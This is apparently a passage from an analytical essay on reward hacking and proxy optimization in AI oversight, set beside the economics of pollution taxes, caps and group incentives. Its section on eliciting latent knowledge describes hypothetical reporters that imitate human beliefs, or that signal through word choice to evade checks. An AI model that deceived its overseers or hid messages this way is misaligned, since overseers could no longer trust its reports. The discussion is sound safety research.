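An overseer who cannot tell which objective is right might look for a score that is safe to raise under all of them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

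Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, but it becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both measures. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

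Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums use different weights, some small change in behavior raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy. But with a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and differs from the true reward.

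A penalized score is still a proxy, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose the evidence allows two objectives that rank policies differently. A score that is unhackable under both must either match both rankings, which is impossible, or be constant and therefore useless. A gap penalty therefore can't guarantee an unhackable score until something rules out one of the objectives.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts even a tiny loss of true reward as hacking, including losses from policies that training would almost never find. A hackable proxy can therefore work well in practice, particularly under light optimization.

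### Eliciting latent knowledge

So far, nobody has known whether C's data are genuine. The system that wrote the report might know, and the overseer could try to ask it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center, examines this possibility. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera goes on showing it. To forecast the picture correctly in those cases, the predictor may have to represent the theft.

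The developers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. Two very different reporters would score equally well on these cases. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer. Their answers match whenever people judge correctly. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. Only the direct translator would report a theft that people cannot see.

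Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If a training method does not favor any of the agents that are equally capable in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome or cover methods that favor some equally capable agents over others, for example based on how the agents work internally.

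Christiano and colleagues had looked for such a preference. They proposed a series of penalties meant to be larger for the human simulator, and for each they described a possible world in which the penalty would fail.

The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping may grow as the predictor becomes larger and its concepts become less like human ones, and the model of human reasoning does not. For a large enough predictor, the simulator may be simpler than the translator.

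Penalizing computation time could favor the translator, because it can look up an answer that the predictor has already found, while the simulator has to reason through a whole human view of the situation. But the lookup may be slower if the predictor is huge and the human reasoning is easy. Christiano and colleagues thought this idea more promising, because a training set full of hard reasoning problems might restore the translator's advantage.

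The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that a theft occurs, while the simulator also needs to know what the camera will show. Penalizing reporters for using later stages of the prediction could therefore favor the translator. But if a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it, what people will believe is settled before the theft is. The simulator can then answer first, so the penalty would favor it instead.

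The translator depends on the exact meaning of one predictor's internal variables. The simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with many predictors, and training could penalize it for that. A simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for its original predictor and giving nonsense answers if it finds another. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description.

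People could look for inconsistency by comparing answers about nearly identical cases. The simulator might admit tampering when it is visible and deny it when a slight change hides it. A more elaborate simulator could keep its answers consistent under every comparison people can make, and this might still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues called their argument here "very far from watertight."

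The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* gave a counterexample to each main type. Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied more with the predictor's state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a simulator could pass by using that state to choose randomly among the worlds that fit the video. Others rewarded answers that helped a second AI system. A reporter could, however, pass information to that system through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people cannot check. Another proposal required small changes in the predictor's state to produce small changes in the answers. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

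Each of these penalties is meant to reduce the gap between a convincing answer and a true one when the overseer doesn't know the true one. Each relies on some other difference between the two reporters and fails if that difference disappears. The counterexamples are hypothetical, so they don't show that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues sought a method that would work even in the worst case, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at about 50%.

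### What could break the tie

All learning from data faces a version of this problem, because any finite set of observations fits many hypotheses. People and machines still learn successfully because they treat some hypotheses as more plausible than others. An overseer needs good enough grounds for a decision, not proof of which world is real.

To choose among the three reports, the overseer needs only the probability p of the sound world. The expected value of C is 9p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds B's 7 when p is above 5/7. The overseer cannot estimate p from the evidence that the two worlds share, because by Bayes' rule evidence that is equally likely in both leaves p unchanged. It could estimate p from past audits. If nine in ten audited reports of this type had proved sound, C would be worth 8.3 on average and the overseer should take it. This assumes that C resembles the audited reports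 in the ways that matter. The overseer can test that assumption by auditing more reports of the same type, but only if somebody is able to audit them.

Choosing the simplest candidate works only if the true objective, or the honest reporter, has a shorter description than the alternatives. In ordinary machine learning, developers can check whether simpler models predict better by testing them on new examples with known answers. Here the known answers cover only the cases that people can judge, and the candidates agree on those cases. A test can expose a bad rule for choosing between candidates, but passing the test is little evidence that the rule chooses correctly where they differ.

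Knowing how the task works is often a firmer basis. In Countdown-Code, the researchers could read the code to confirm that only tampering would let a wrong answer pass. The model of raters' beliefs that Lang and colleagues require is harder to establish. Experimenters can test it by hiding known facts from raters and seeing what the raters conclude, but must then assume that raters reason the same way about facts nobody knows.

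Varying the environment can also help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited ideal feedback in one environment can leave some ambiguity about a reward, because the layout never forces a choice between certain features. A second layout may force that choice. The method assumes that the same reward applies in both environments. It does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every state.

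Developers can also create training cases in which they know more than a reviewer would. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses this method to train an honest persona. The model that writes the training data is shown which of two answers came from biased instructions. A reviewer who saw only the answers would lack that information, so honesty fits these cases more easily than imitating the reviewer does. Using the persona elsewhere assumes that it is also honest about facts the developers do not know, and they cannot check that directly.

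*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) relies on a bolder extrapolation. The model is trained under oversight of varying quality and told which quality applies, in the hope that it will respond well when asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had already considered similar proposals and objected that a model might learn to imitate an evaluator only somewhat better than those in training, whom a clever enough deception could still fool. Labeling the training data by quality of oversight might prevent this, but the model could then learn how the labeled data was produced, and its behavior would be unpredictable at a level of quality that had never occurred.

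## Taxes on harms that cannot be measured

Governments face a similar problem when they tax pollution. To make a tax reflect the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbors, a government must put a price on things like illness and a spoiled view. Economists have studied for decades what a government should do when it doesn't know that price. Their answers depend on whether the government lacks information about the damage or about the cost of preventing it.

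### What the tax requires

An *externality* is an effect on people who have no part in the activity that causes it. A factory pays for its labor and fuel but not for the damage its smoke does, so it has no financial reason to limit the smoke. The economist Arthur Pigou made this gap between private and social cost famous in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A *Pigouvian tax* equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. As Lewin (1982) explains in *Pollution Externalities*, a factory that pays this tax on top of its own costs faces the full cost to society.

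Suppose a factory emits e tons of smoke a day. Emitting one more ton saves the factory 12 − e dollars in cleaning costs and does e/2 dollars of damage. Without a tax, the factory emits 12 tons, the point at which another ton saves it nothing. The best level is 8 tons, where another ton would save $4 and do $4 of damage. A tax of $4 a ton reduces emissions to this level, because any ton beyond the eighth would cost the factory more in tax than it saved. The tax raises total savings minus total damage from $36 a day to $48.

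To set this tax, the government has to know the damage in dollars. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, doubted that anyone would have such figures soon, because too many activities harm too many people and much of the harm has no market price. Berta (2020), in *Efficiency Without Optimality*, a history of these proposals, notes that Baumol added the psychological harm of pollution in a 1972 article. This harm is hard to measure because a whole population shares it.

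The correct tax equals the damage that another unit would do at the best level of pollution. That may differ greatly from the damage it does now, so measuring today's damage would not be enough to set the tax. In Baumol and Oates's example, each extra unit of a factory's output causes 50 cents of damage, but would cause only 20 cents once the factory had installed the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would reduce the activity too much. In the first example, when the factory emits 12 tons, another ton does $6 of damage. A $6 tax would cut emissions too far, to 6 tons, and leave a net benefit of only $45, because preventing the last two tons costs more than the damage they would do.

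The government therefore seems to need to know the optimum before it can set the tax, although the tax was meant to let the factory find it. The government could try to find it by trial and error, charging for the current damage, measuring again after the factory responds and then changing the rate. In the example, a $6 tax leads to 6 tons, where another ton does $3 of damage. A $3 tax then leads to 9 tons, and later rounds approach 8.

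Trial and error does not always work. If another ton did e dollars of damage instead of e/2, the best level would be 6 tons, with a $6 tax. If emissions started at 12 tons, the government would charge $12 and emissions would stop. Another ton would then do no damage, so the government would drop the tax and emissions would return to 12 tons. Baumol and Oates warned that the process might never settle. They also doubted that a government could keep revising such a difficult calculation.

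Prices can even lead away from the optimum, as Baumol and Oates's later textbook explains in the chapter *Detrimental Externalities and Nonconvexities in the Production Set* (1988). Suppose the smoke drives every neighbor away. Another ton then harms nobody, so a tax equal to the harm from another ton would be zero, even if everyone would be better off with clean air and the neighbors back.

### A standard in place of a damage estimate

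Baumol accepted the Pigouvian tax in principle. In his 1972 article, which Lewin quotes, he wrote that Pigou's taxes are "generally those required for an optimal allocation of resources." But he and Oates thought governments should stop trying to calculate them. They proposed that a government choose a standard for something it can measure, such as the oxygen content of a river, and tax emissions at whatever rate achieves it. If the river falls short of the standard, the government raises the rate. This is also trial and error, but the government only has to measure the river each round, without estimating the damage.

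The tax then meets the standard at the lowest cost. Suppose a modern factory and an old one each emit 10 tons, and the government wants to cut the total by half. Cutting *a* tons costs the modern factory *a*²/2 dollars, and cutting *b* tons costs the old one 2*b*² dollars. If each has to cut 5 tons, the total cost is $62.50. A tax of $8 a ton leads the modern factory to cut 8 tons and the old one to cut 2, which costs $40 in total. Each factory stops when cutting another ton would cost more than the tax, so no other division of the 10 tons would be cheaper. The government finds this division without knowing either factory's costs.

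Baumol and Oates proved the result for any firms that minimize their production costs, even if they pursue growth or market share rather than profit. The proof assumes that no firm can influence the tax rate or the prices of what it buys. They cited a case in which uniform taxes would have achieved a given water quality for about half the cost of direct controls.

The economist John Dales proposed tradable pollution permits at about the same time. According to Berta, he also wanted a workable policy that did not require calculating the damage. Dales, Baumol and Oates all left politicians to decide how much pollution was acceptable. Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian Taxes and Bounties* (2017) points out that Pigou had already distinguished the theoretical case for intervention from what happens when politicians carry it out.

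The standards approach does not ensure that the level of pollution is right. The $8 tax cuts 10 tons at the lowest cost, but cutting 5 or 15 might have been better. Baumol and Oates called the standards "somewhat arbitrary," and Baumol conceded in 1972 that the approach "sweeps those difficulties under the rug." They recommended the approach only where pollution clearly did serious harm and was affordable to reduce. Elsewhere, meeting an arbitrary standard could leave society worse off.

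A measurable standard can also leave out part of the harm. A common measure of water pollution is the oxygen that waste uses up as it decomposes. Baumol and Oates noted that some inorganic poisons use none, because they do not decompose, so a charge on oxygen use alone would miss them. Metcalf and colleagues (1999) found few, if any, actual environmental taxes that fall on pollution itself. Most fall on a proxy, such as an input or product correlated with pollution.

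An overseer could do the same with an AI system by setting a limit on something measurable, such as the failure rate on hidden tests or how far a policy may move from a trusted one, and raising the penalty until the system stayed within the limit. The overseer would still not know whether the limit was right. Baumol and Oates's condition for using a standard is also hard to meet here, because less optimization is not always better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so a very strict limit would have sacrificed real improvement.

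### Taxes, caps and two kinds of uncertainty

A government can cap emissions instead of taxing them. If it knows all the costs and damage, a $4 tax and an 8-ton cap have the same effect on the factory. Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which is better when the government is uncertain about them.

Suppose that when the factory emits e tons, its saving from another ton is equally likely to be 15 − e or 9 − e dollars. The factory knows which, but the government has to set a tax or a cap before it finds out. If another ton does e/2 dollars of damage, the factory should emit 10 tons when cleaning is expensive and 6 when it is cheap. A cap of 8 tons is off by 2 tons in both cases. With a $4 tax, the factory emits 11 tons when cleaning is expensive and 5 when it is cheap, which is off by only 1 ton in each case.

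The table compares this case with one in which damage rises four times as fast. In the second case, the best fixed tax is $8 and the best cap is 4 tons.

| Damage from another ton | Ideal emissions | Emissions with the tax | Emissions with the cap | Average loss with the tax | Average loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e/2 | 10 or 6 | 11 or 5 | 8 | $0.75 | $3.00 |
| 2e | 5 or 3 | 7 or 1 | 4 | $6.00 | $1.50 |

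The tax lets emissions vary with the factory's costs. This is useful when an extra ton does about as much harm as the one before, but dangerous when the harm rises steeply. Weitzman's formula for the tax's average advantage over the cap is

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the unknown part of the marginal cost of cleaning. C″ is how fast that marginal cost rises as the factory cleans more. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit of cleaning changes, and it is negative because each further ton removed does less good. In the table, σ² is 9 and C″ is 1. On average, the tax is better by $2.25 when B″ is −1/2, and the cap is better by $4.50 when B″ is −2.

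Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that the comparison limits the government to a single tax rate. In the case where another ton does e/2 dollars of damage, the government could instead charge a total of e²/4 dollars, the full damage from e tons. The factory would then choose 10 tons or 6, whichever is optimal. Weitzman had set such schedules aside as too complicated to use in practice. With such a schedule, the government doesn't need to know the factory's costs or the optimal level of emissions, but it does need to know the damage at every level.

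Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in Weitzman's formula. Suppose the government knows that the factory saves 12 − e dollars from another ton, but the damage from that ton may be $3 higher or lower than e/2. The factory does not respond to the damage, so it emits 8 tons under either the tax or the cap. The right level is 6 tons if the damage is higher and 10 if it is lower. Both instruments lose $3 on average, so this uncertainty gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

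This changes if damage and cleaning costs tend to be high together. On hot, still days, for example, high demand for electricity may make it expensive for a power plant to cut its emissions, while the weather makes those emissions more harmful. Suppose the damage is $3 above e/2 when cleaning is expensive and $3 below it when cleaning is cheap. The best level is then 8 tons in both cases, so the cap is exactly right, while the tax gives 11 tons or 5 and loses $6.75 on average. If damage is low when cleaning is expensive, the tax is better by $11.25.

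Weitzman included this correction in a footnote. It subtracts the covariance between marginal cost and marginal benefit, divided by C″. In *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, Stavins (1996) observed that environmental economists had nevertheless spent two decades treating uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice. He showed that the correlation can reverse a preference for a tax.

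A proxy can produce the same correlation. Report C has the highest score partly because the proxy overrates it most, so rejecting C appears to lose the most value, although accepting it does the most harm. A fixed penalty on a warning sign, such as length, may then be too small to change the choice.

### Which information the overseer lacks

Economists have also designed schemes that give polluters a reason to reveal their cleaning costs. In the classic example, Evan Kwerel's *To Tell the Truth* (1977), firms report their costs and the government issues tradable licenses to emit. It sets the number of licenses so that the reported cost of preventing another ton of emissions equals the damage from that ton, and it offers to buy back unused licenses at that price.

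Suppose that when an industry emits e tons, another ton saves it 12 − e dollars and does e/2 dollars of damage. If the firms report their savings truthfully, the government issues 8 licenses and the price is $4. If they exaggerate their savings as 15 − e, it issues 10 licenses and offers $5 for unused ones, so nobody sells a license for less. If they report only 9 − e, it issues 6 licenses, and competition for them raises the price to $6. The firms have to buy their licenses, so lying in either direction costs them money. Each firm does best to tell the truth if it expects the others to do so.

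The government can run this scheme only if it knows the damage. Suppose it believes that another ton does e/5 dollars of damage when the true figure is e/2. The firms still have every reason to tell the truth, but the government issues 10 licenses, two more than it should.

Kwerel assumes that the government knows the damage from pollution. For an AI overseer, the equivalent of that damage is the gap, which it cannot measure. A firm's cleaning cost corresponds to the proxy score that a system gives up by avoiding overrated outputs. The overseer can measure this loss by training the system under several penalties and comparing the proxy scores, but even honest reports of the loss would not reveal the gap.

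### The social cost of carbon

Estimates of damage can remain far apart even after decades of research. The *social cost of carbon* is the estimated harm, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A Pigouvian carbon tax would equal this amount. The United States has no federal carbon tax, but its agencies have used the figure to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations.

Official US estimates have ranged from a few dollars a ton to several hundred. The first Trump administration used about $1 to $7 and counted only damage within the United States. The Biden administration returned to counting worldwide damage and used an interim figure of $51. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a ton emitted in 2020 did $190 of damage, with alternative estimates of $120 and $340.

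The EPA's three figures differ because they use different discount rates, which determine how much less a dollar of future damage counts than a dollar of damage today. The lowest figure uses a rate of 2.5%, the middle one 2% and the highest 1.5%. Better climate measurements could not settle which rate to use, because the choice depends partly on what people today owe later generations. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had the same difficulty, since no amount of data about behavior could replace assumptions about what people value.

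In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of federal agencies that had produced the earlier estimates and withdrew its work. He also ordered the EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. In May 2025, the White House budget office told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law required it.

A rough estimate can still be better than none. In the first factory example, any tax below $8, twice the correct rate, leaves society better off than no tax. But this depends on knowing that smoke does harm, so that a modest tax at least moves emissions in the right direction.

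### Taxing AI or testing it

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study taxes on the harm that AI systems do to people other than their users. Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release a system to everyone or test it on a limited group, which may produce public information about its risks. In the second, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, who cannot observe the developer's beliefs.

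A simplified example shows why taxes go wrong. Suppose each user gains $10 from the system, and the developer charges them the full $10. The harm to others is either $4 or $40 per user. The regulator puts the chance of the higher figure at one in four, so it expects $13 of harm per user and wants a test first. The developer puts the chance at one in ten and expects $7.60.

The regulator could tax harm after it occurs. Under that tax, the developer expects to pay only $7.60 per user, so it releases the system to everyone at once. If it shared the regulator's beliefs, it would expect to pay $13 per user and would start with a test.

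The regulator could instead charge the expected harm, $13 per user, in advance. An immediate full release would then lose money, but the developer would now run too large a test. It thinks the test has a 90% chance of showing that the harm is only $4 per user, which would leave a profit of $6 per user after tax. The developer therefore values that chance at $5.40 per user, while the regulator, who puts the probability at 75%, values it at only $4.50. A larger test is more likely to produce information, so the developer exposes more people than the regulator would.

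An extra charge could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator could not set it without knowing what the developer believes. Asking the developer would not help, because it could lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator limit the size of the test and then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs to do this. In their model, this policy produces the best possible outcome as judged by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who is too pessimistic will block useful systems.

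Their argument is mainly against taxes with a fixed rate per user. They note that a more complicated tax, which took away a developer's revenue unless the developer chose the right test size, would work as well as direct limits. They also cite a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans in which unrestricted taxes on expected harm achieve the best outcome, but their model adds developers' private beliefs. Taxes on actual harm are weaker still when developers cannot pay for large disasters or when nobody can trace a harm to a particular system.

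Guerreiro and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper already recommended testing before release. It assumed that developers suffer from the external harm as much as any household. The revision also covers developers who do not suffer from it at all, and cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case of testing on a limited group.

Testing helps because it gives the regulator new information. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the harm per user during the test equals the long-run harm per user plus a random error that averages zero, so even a small test gives an unbiased estimate. The assumption is doubtful for one of their examples, political polarization, which might appear only after millions of people have adopted a system.

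### How far the comparison goes

A gap penalty most resembles the tax schedule that Kaplow and Shavell recommend, because it sets a separate penalty for each output. The overseer doesn't have to know in advance which output is best.

Baumol and Oates's distinction between current damage and damage at the optimum also applies to the alignment gap. An overseer might estimate the gap accurately on a system's current outputs. But once training with the penalty changes the system's behavior, the overseer needs accurate estimates for the new outputs, which may contain errors that the old ones did not.

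The comparison is weaker for the direction of the error. A government can be confident that smoke does harm even if it cannot say how much. An overseer who has already corrected the proxy for everything it knows has no similar confidence about the direction of the remaining gap, because the gap's expected value is zero. A small penalty in the wrong direction makes the ranking worse, so the overseer cannot safely start small, as a government can with a low tax.

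A pollution tax also combines information from two parties. The government knows the damage and the factory knows its cleaning costs, so together they can reach 8 tons even though neither knows enough to choose that level alone. The tax would still be useful even if the government knew the damage perfectly. But an overseer who knew the gap on every output would also know V, and could train the system on V directly instead of penalizing the gap.

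The system can produce and compare far more outputs than the overseer could examine. A penalty could use that ability if the overseer had a rule for estimating the gap that was easy to apply and accurate on new outputs. In Countdown-Code, comparing the returned files with the originals was such a rule. For report C, the rule would have to distinguish genuine data from invented data.

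## Charging for outcomes when conduct is hidden

A government can tax a factory's smoke because it can meter the chimney. Taxing farms for polluting a lake is harder, because rain washes in fertilizer from many fields at once and a test of the water shows only the total. Economists call this *nonpoint pollution*. An overseer has a similar problem when software written by a dozen AI agents fails in use and nobody can trace the failure to one agent's work.

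### A tax on the total

The economist Kathleen Segerson proposed charging every farm for the pollution of the whole lake. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, described the scheme in a working paper, and the journal version followed in Segerson (1988). Each farm pays

t · (measured pollution − target)

where t is the tax rate. If the lake is cleaner than the target, the payment is negative and the farm receives a subsidy. Segerson also considered a fixed fine on every farm whenever pollution exceeds the target, either alone or combined with the tax.

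The numbers in a later laboratory test show why the tax can work. In *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer (2019) had six identical "farms" choose how much fertilizer and other inputs to use. A farm using x units earned 400 − 10(6 − x)² and emitted x units of pollution, each of which did 52 of damage. Without a tax, a farm earns most by using 6 units, so the group emits 36. Suppose every farm must pay 52 for each unit by which the group exceeds a target of 18. Going from 2 units to 3 adds 70 to a farm's income, which is more than the tax, but going from 3 to 4 adds only 50. Each farm therefore stops at 3, and the group emits 18, the best total available in the experiment.

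A farm can't control the part of its bill that comes from its neighbors' pollution, but it can cut its own emissions, and it pays for all the damage that its last unit does. Splitting the bill would remove this incentive. If each farm paid a sixth of the damage, cutting from 6 units to 5 would save it less than 9 in tax and cost it 10 in income, so nobody would cut. However, when each farm pays the full rate, the farms together pay far more than the damage. With the lake two units over target, the six farms pay 624 for 104 of harm. Segerson saw no reason why the two sums should match, and with the target at 18, nobody pays anything once every farm has cut to 3.

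Weather also affects the lake, so a careful farm may owe tax after a storm and a careless one may owe none after a dry month. Farmers who care only about their average bill still have an incentive to be careful, because more effort lowers that average.

The regulator no longer has to watch any farm, but it still has to test the water and set a price on the pollution. As with the factory's tax, the right rate is the damage that one more unit of pollution would do when total pollution is at its best level. To set a fixed fine, the regulator must estimate how much each farm's effort reduces the chance of missing the target. Segerson listed cleaning costs, damage and each polluter's effect on the water among the things a regulator would have to estimate in advance.

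The tax therefore solves the problem of tracing harm to its source, but the harm must still show up in the total. An overseer could apply the same idea to the dozen agents, because if the software fails in use, that is some evidence of its true value. The idea would not help with report C if nobody ever learned whether the data were real.

### What groups did in the laboratory

Palm-Forster and colleagues tested the tax on 156 students at the University of Delaware, in groups of six. They compared it with a subsidy of 400 per participant, which fell by 52 for each excess unit, the same rate as the tax. In one version, participants could protect the subsidy by buying a conservation technology that cost 150 and halved their emissions. The second-to-last column gives the share of the possible improvement in social welfare that the groups achieved.

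| Policy | Average group pollution | Share of possible gain | Share buying the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 6% | 3% |
| Tax on the total | 19.5 | 75% | 9% |
| Loss of subsidy | 19.7 | 77% | 7% |
| Loss of subsidy, with exemption | 20.0 | 38% | 50% |

The tax brought pollution close to the best level of 18, although participants could not see or punish one another's choices. The exemption barely changed pollution but halved the gain. It rewarded the one action a regulator could easily verify, and half the participants took it even though using less fertilizer was a cheaper way to reduce emissions.

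A group can also meet its target when its members make poor individual choices. Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, gave groups of six a total emissions target of 150 and a tax or subsidy of 0.3 per unit of difference from it. Mixed groups did best if three large polluters emitted 50 each and three small ones emitted nothing. If all six emitted 25, the total would still be 150, but the group would achieve only 88.9% of the possible gain. Average totals ranged from 151 to 197, depending on how similar the participants were and how much they knew about one another.

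Subsidies create a further problem when polluters can talk to each other. In Spraggon's design, cutting one unit of pollution prevents 0.3 of damage but raises the group's combined subsidy by 1.8, because all six members are paid for it. The group therefore earns the most by cutting all its pollution, far more than is worthwhile. In *An Experimental Test of Ambient-Based Mechanisms for Nonpoint Source Pollution Control*, Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2002) found that the combined tax and subsidy met the target when participants could not discuss their plans, but led groups to cut pollution far too much when they could. The fixed fine failed without discussion and worked better with it, since nobody wants to pay for cleaning up if others don't and the group is fined anyway.

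Segerson (2022), in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, reviews two decades of such experiments and finds that groups mostly behave as the theory predicts. A tax without a subsidy, with its threshold at the best level of pollution, still works when polluters cooperate, because at that level they owe no tax that they could reduce. Real examples are rarer, but Hawaii's swordfish fleet has a collective limit on the sea turtles it accidentally catches. Reaching a limit of this kind usually closes the whole fishery. Farmers have resisted charges on a group's pollution partly because a farm that spends heavily on prevention may still have to pay for its neighbors' neglect.

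### Weaker rewards when some work goes unmeasured

Sometimes even the total leaves out part of what matters. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their time between tasks, some easier for an employer to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would prepare pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test did not cover.

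Imagine a teacher who, on a fixed salary, spends four hours a day on tested skills and four on everything else. A bonus for test results draws more time into test preparation, and each extra hour takes half an hour from the untested work. The teacher gives up free time for the rest. If an hour on tested skills is worth $30 to the school, the obvious bonus is $30. But each such hour also displaces half an hour of other teaching. When that teaching is worth $30 an hour too, the best bonus is only $15. When it is worth $60 an hour, the best bonus is zero. In general,

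best bonus = B₁ − s · B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work, and s is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. The bonus should be smaller still if test results are partly luck and the teacher dislikes risk. If the two kinds of work help each other, s is negative and the bonus should be larger than $30.

This explains why so many employers pay a fixed salary even when they could measure some of the work. The equivalent for an AI overseer is to optimize the proxy less strongly, which gives up some of the improvement that the proxy measures. Choosing how strongly to optimize still requires some information about V: what the neglected qualities are worth and how quickly optimization displaces them. But these are averages over many outputs. A school can know roughly what test preparation displaces without grading any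 student's curiosity, whereas a gap penalty requires enough information about individual outputs to distinguish report C from report B.

### Attributes left out of an AI's objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if the measured reward is not weakened at all. In its model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in an AI system's objective. More of each attribute is better but uses up limited resources. The system then increases its score on the objective indefinitely.

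"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the scores on these four attributes, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the service starts with 3 each on revenue and engagement and 6 each on diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. At first, the system uses spare resources and makes worthwhile trades, and the total can rise to its maximum of 20, with 5 on each attribute. But the system keeps increasing the proxy, and if no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each on revenue and engagement and nothing on the other two. The proxy has risen from 6 to 14.1, while the true total has fallen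 from 18 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the system can use up whatever is left of it to gain a little more of something in the proxy. Their main theorem assumes that, for any level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that moving too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Under this assumption, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level. The assumption is likely to hold when each further gain in an attribute adds less value, or requires giving up more of other attributes, than the one before.

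The philosopher Sven Neth accepts that incomplete proxies are dangerous but doesn't accept this explanation. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem shows only that optimization would be disastrous if an omitted attribute could fall far enough, and perhaps it can't. If the recommendation service had started with 1 on every attribute, optimizing the same proxy would have raised the total from 4 to 14.1. The compactness condition also excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things get.

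Neth's replacement depends on where the world starts. Some omitted attribute must matter so much that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. In the example that starts at 18, no state without community well-being can score above about 17.3, so fully optimizing the proxy must leave the designer worse off. Whether pessimism is justified is therefore a factual question about how much good the omitted attributes do now. Neither result shows how fast the decline happens, and a system that stops early may do only good.

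One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to have the system leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. Every gain on the proxy is then a real gain, and in the example the total would rise from 18 to about 19.5. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a system preserve a large and unknown set of attributes.

The designer could also revise the proxy as the world changes, always including the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. At the start, these are revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable and the designer should stop. This guarantees improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to respond. If the system may waste resources, the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off at once. If each attribute brings steadily diminishing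 returns, revising the proxy while holding everything outside it fixed leads to the best state.

Neth's objection to revising the proxy is another form of the circularity argument. To know which attributes matter most at each moment, the designer has to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and a designer who could do that would not need a proxy. Neth prefers the less demanding rule of optimizing until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This rule requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, which people can sometimes judge without quantifying it. It can still fail if the damage appears late or has another cause. In the recommendation example, the designer would need to notice true value starting to fall at 20 while revenue and engagement were both still rising.

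### Damages after a near miss

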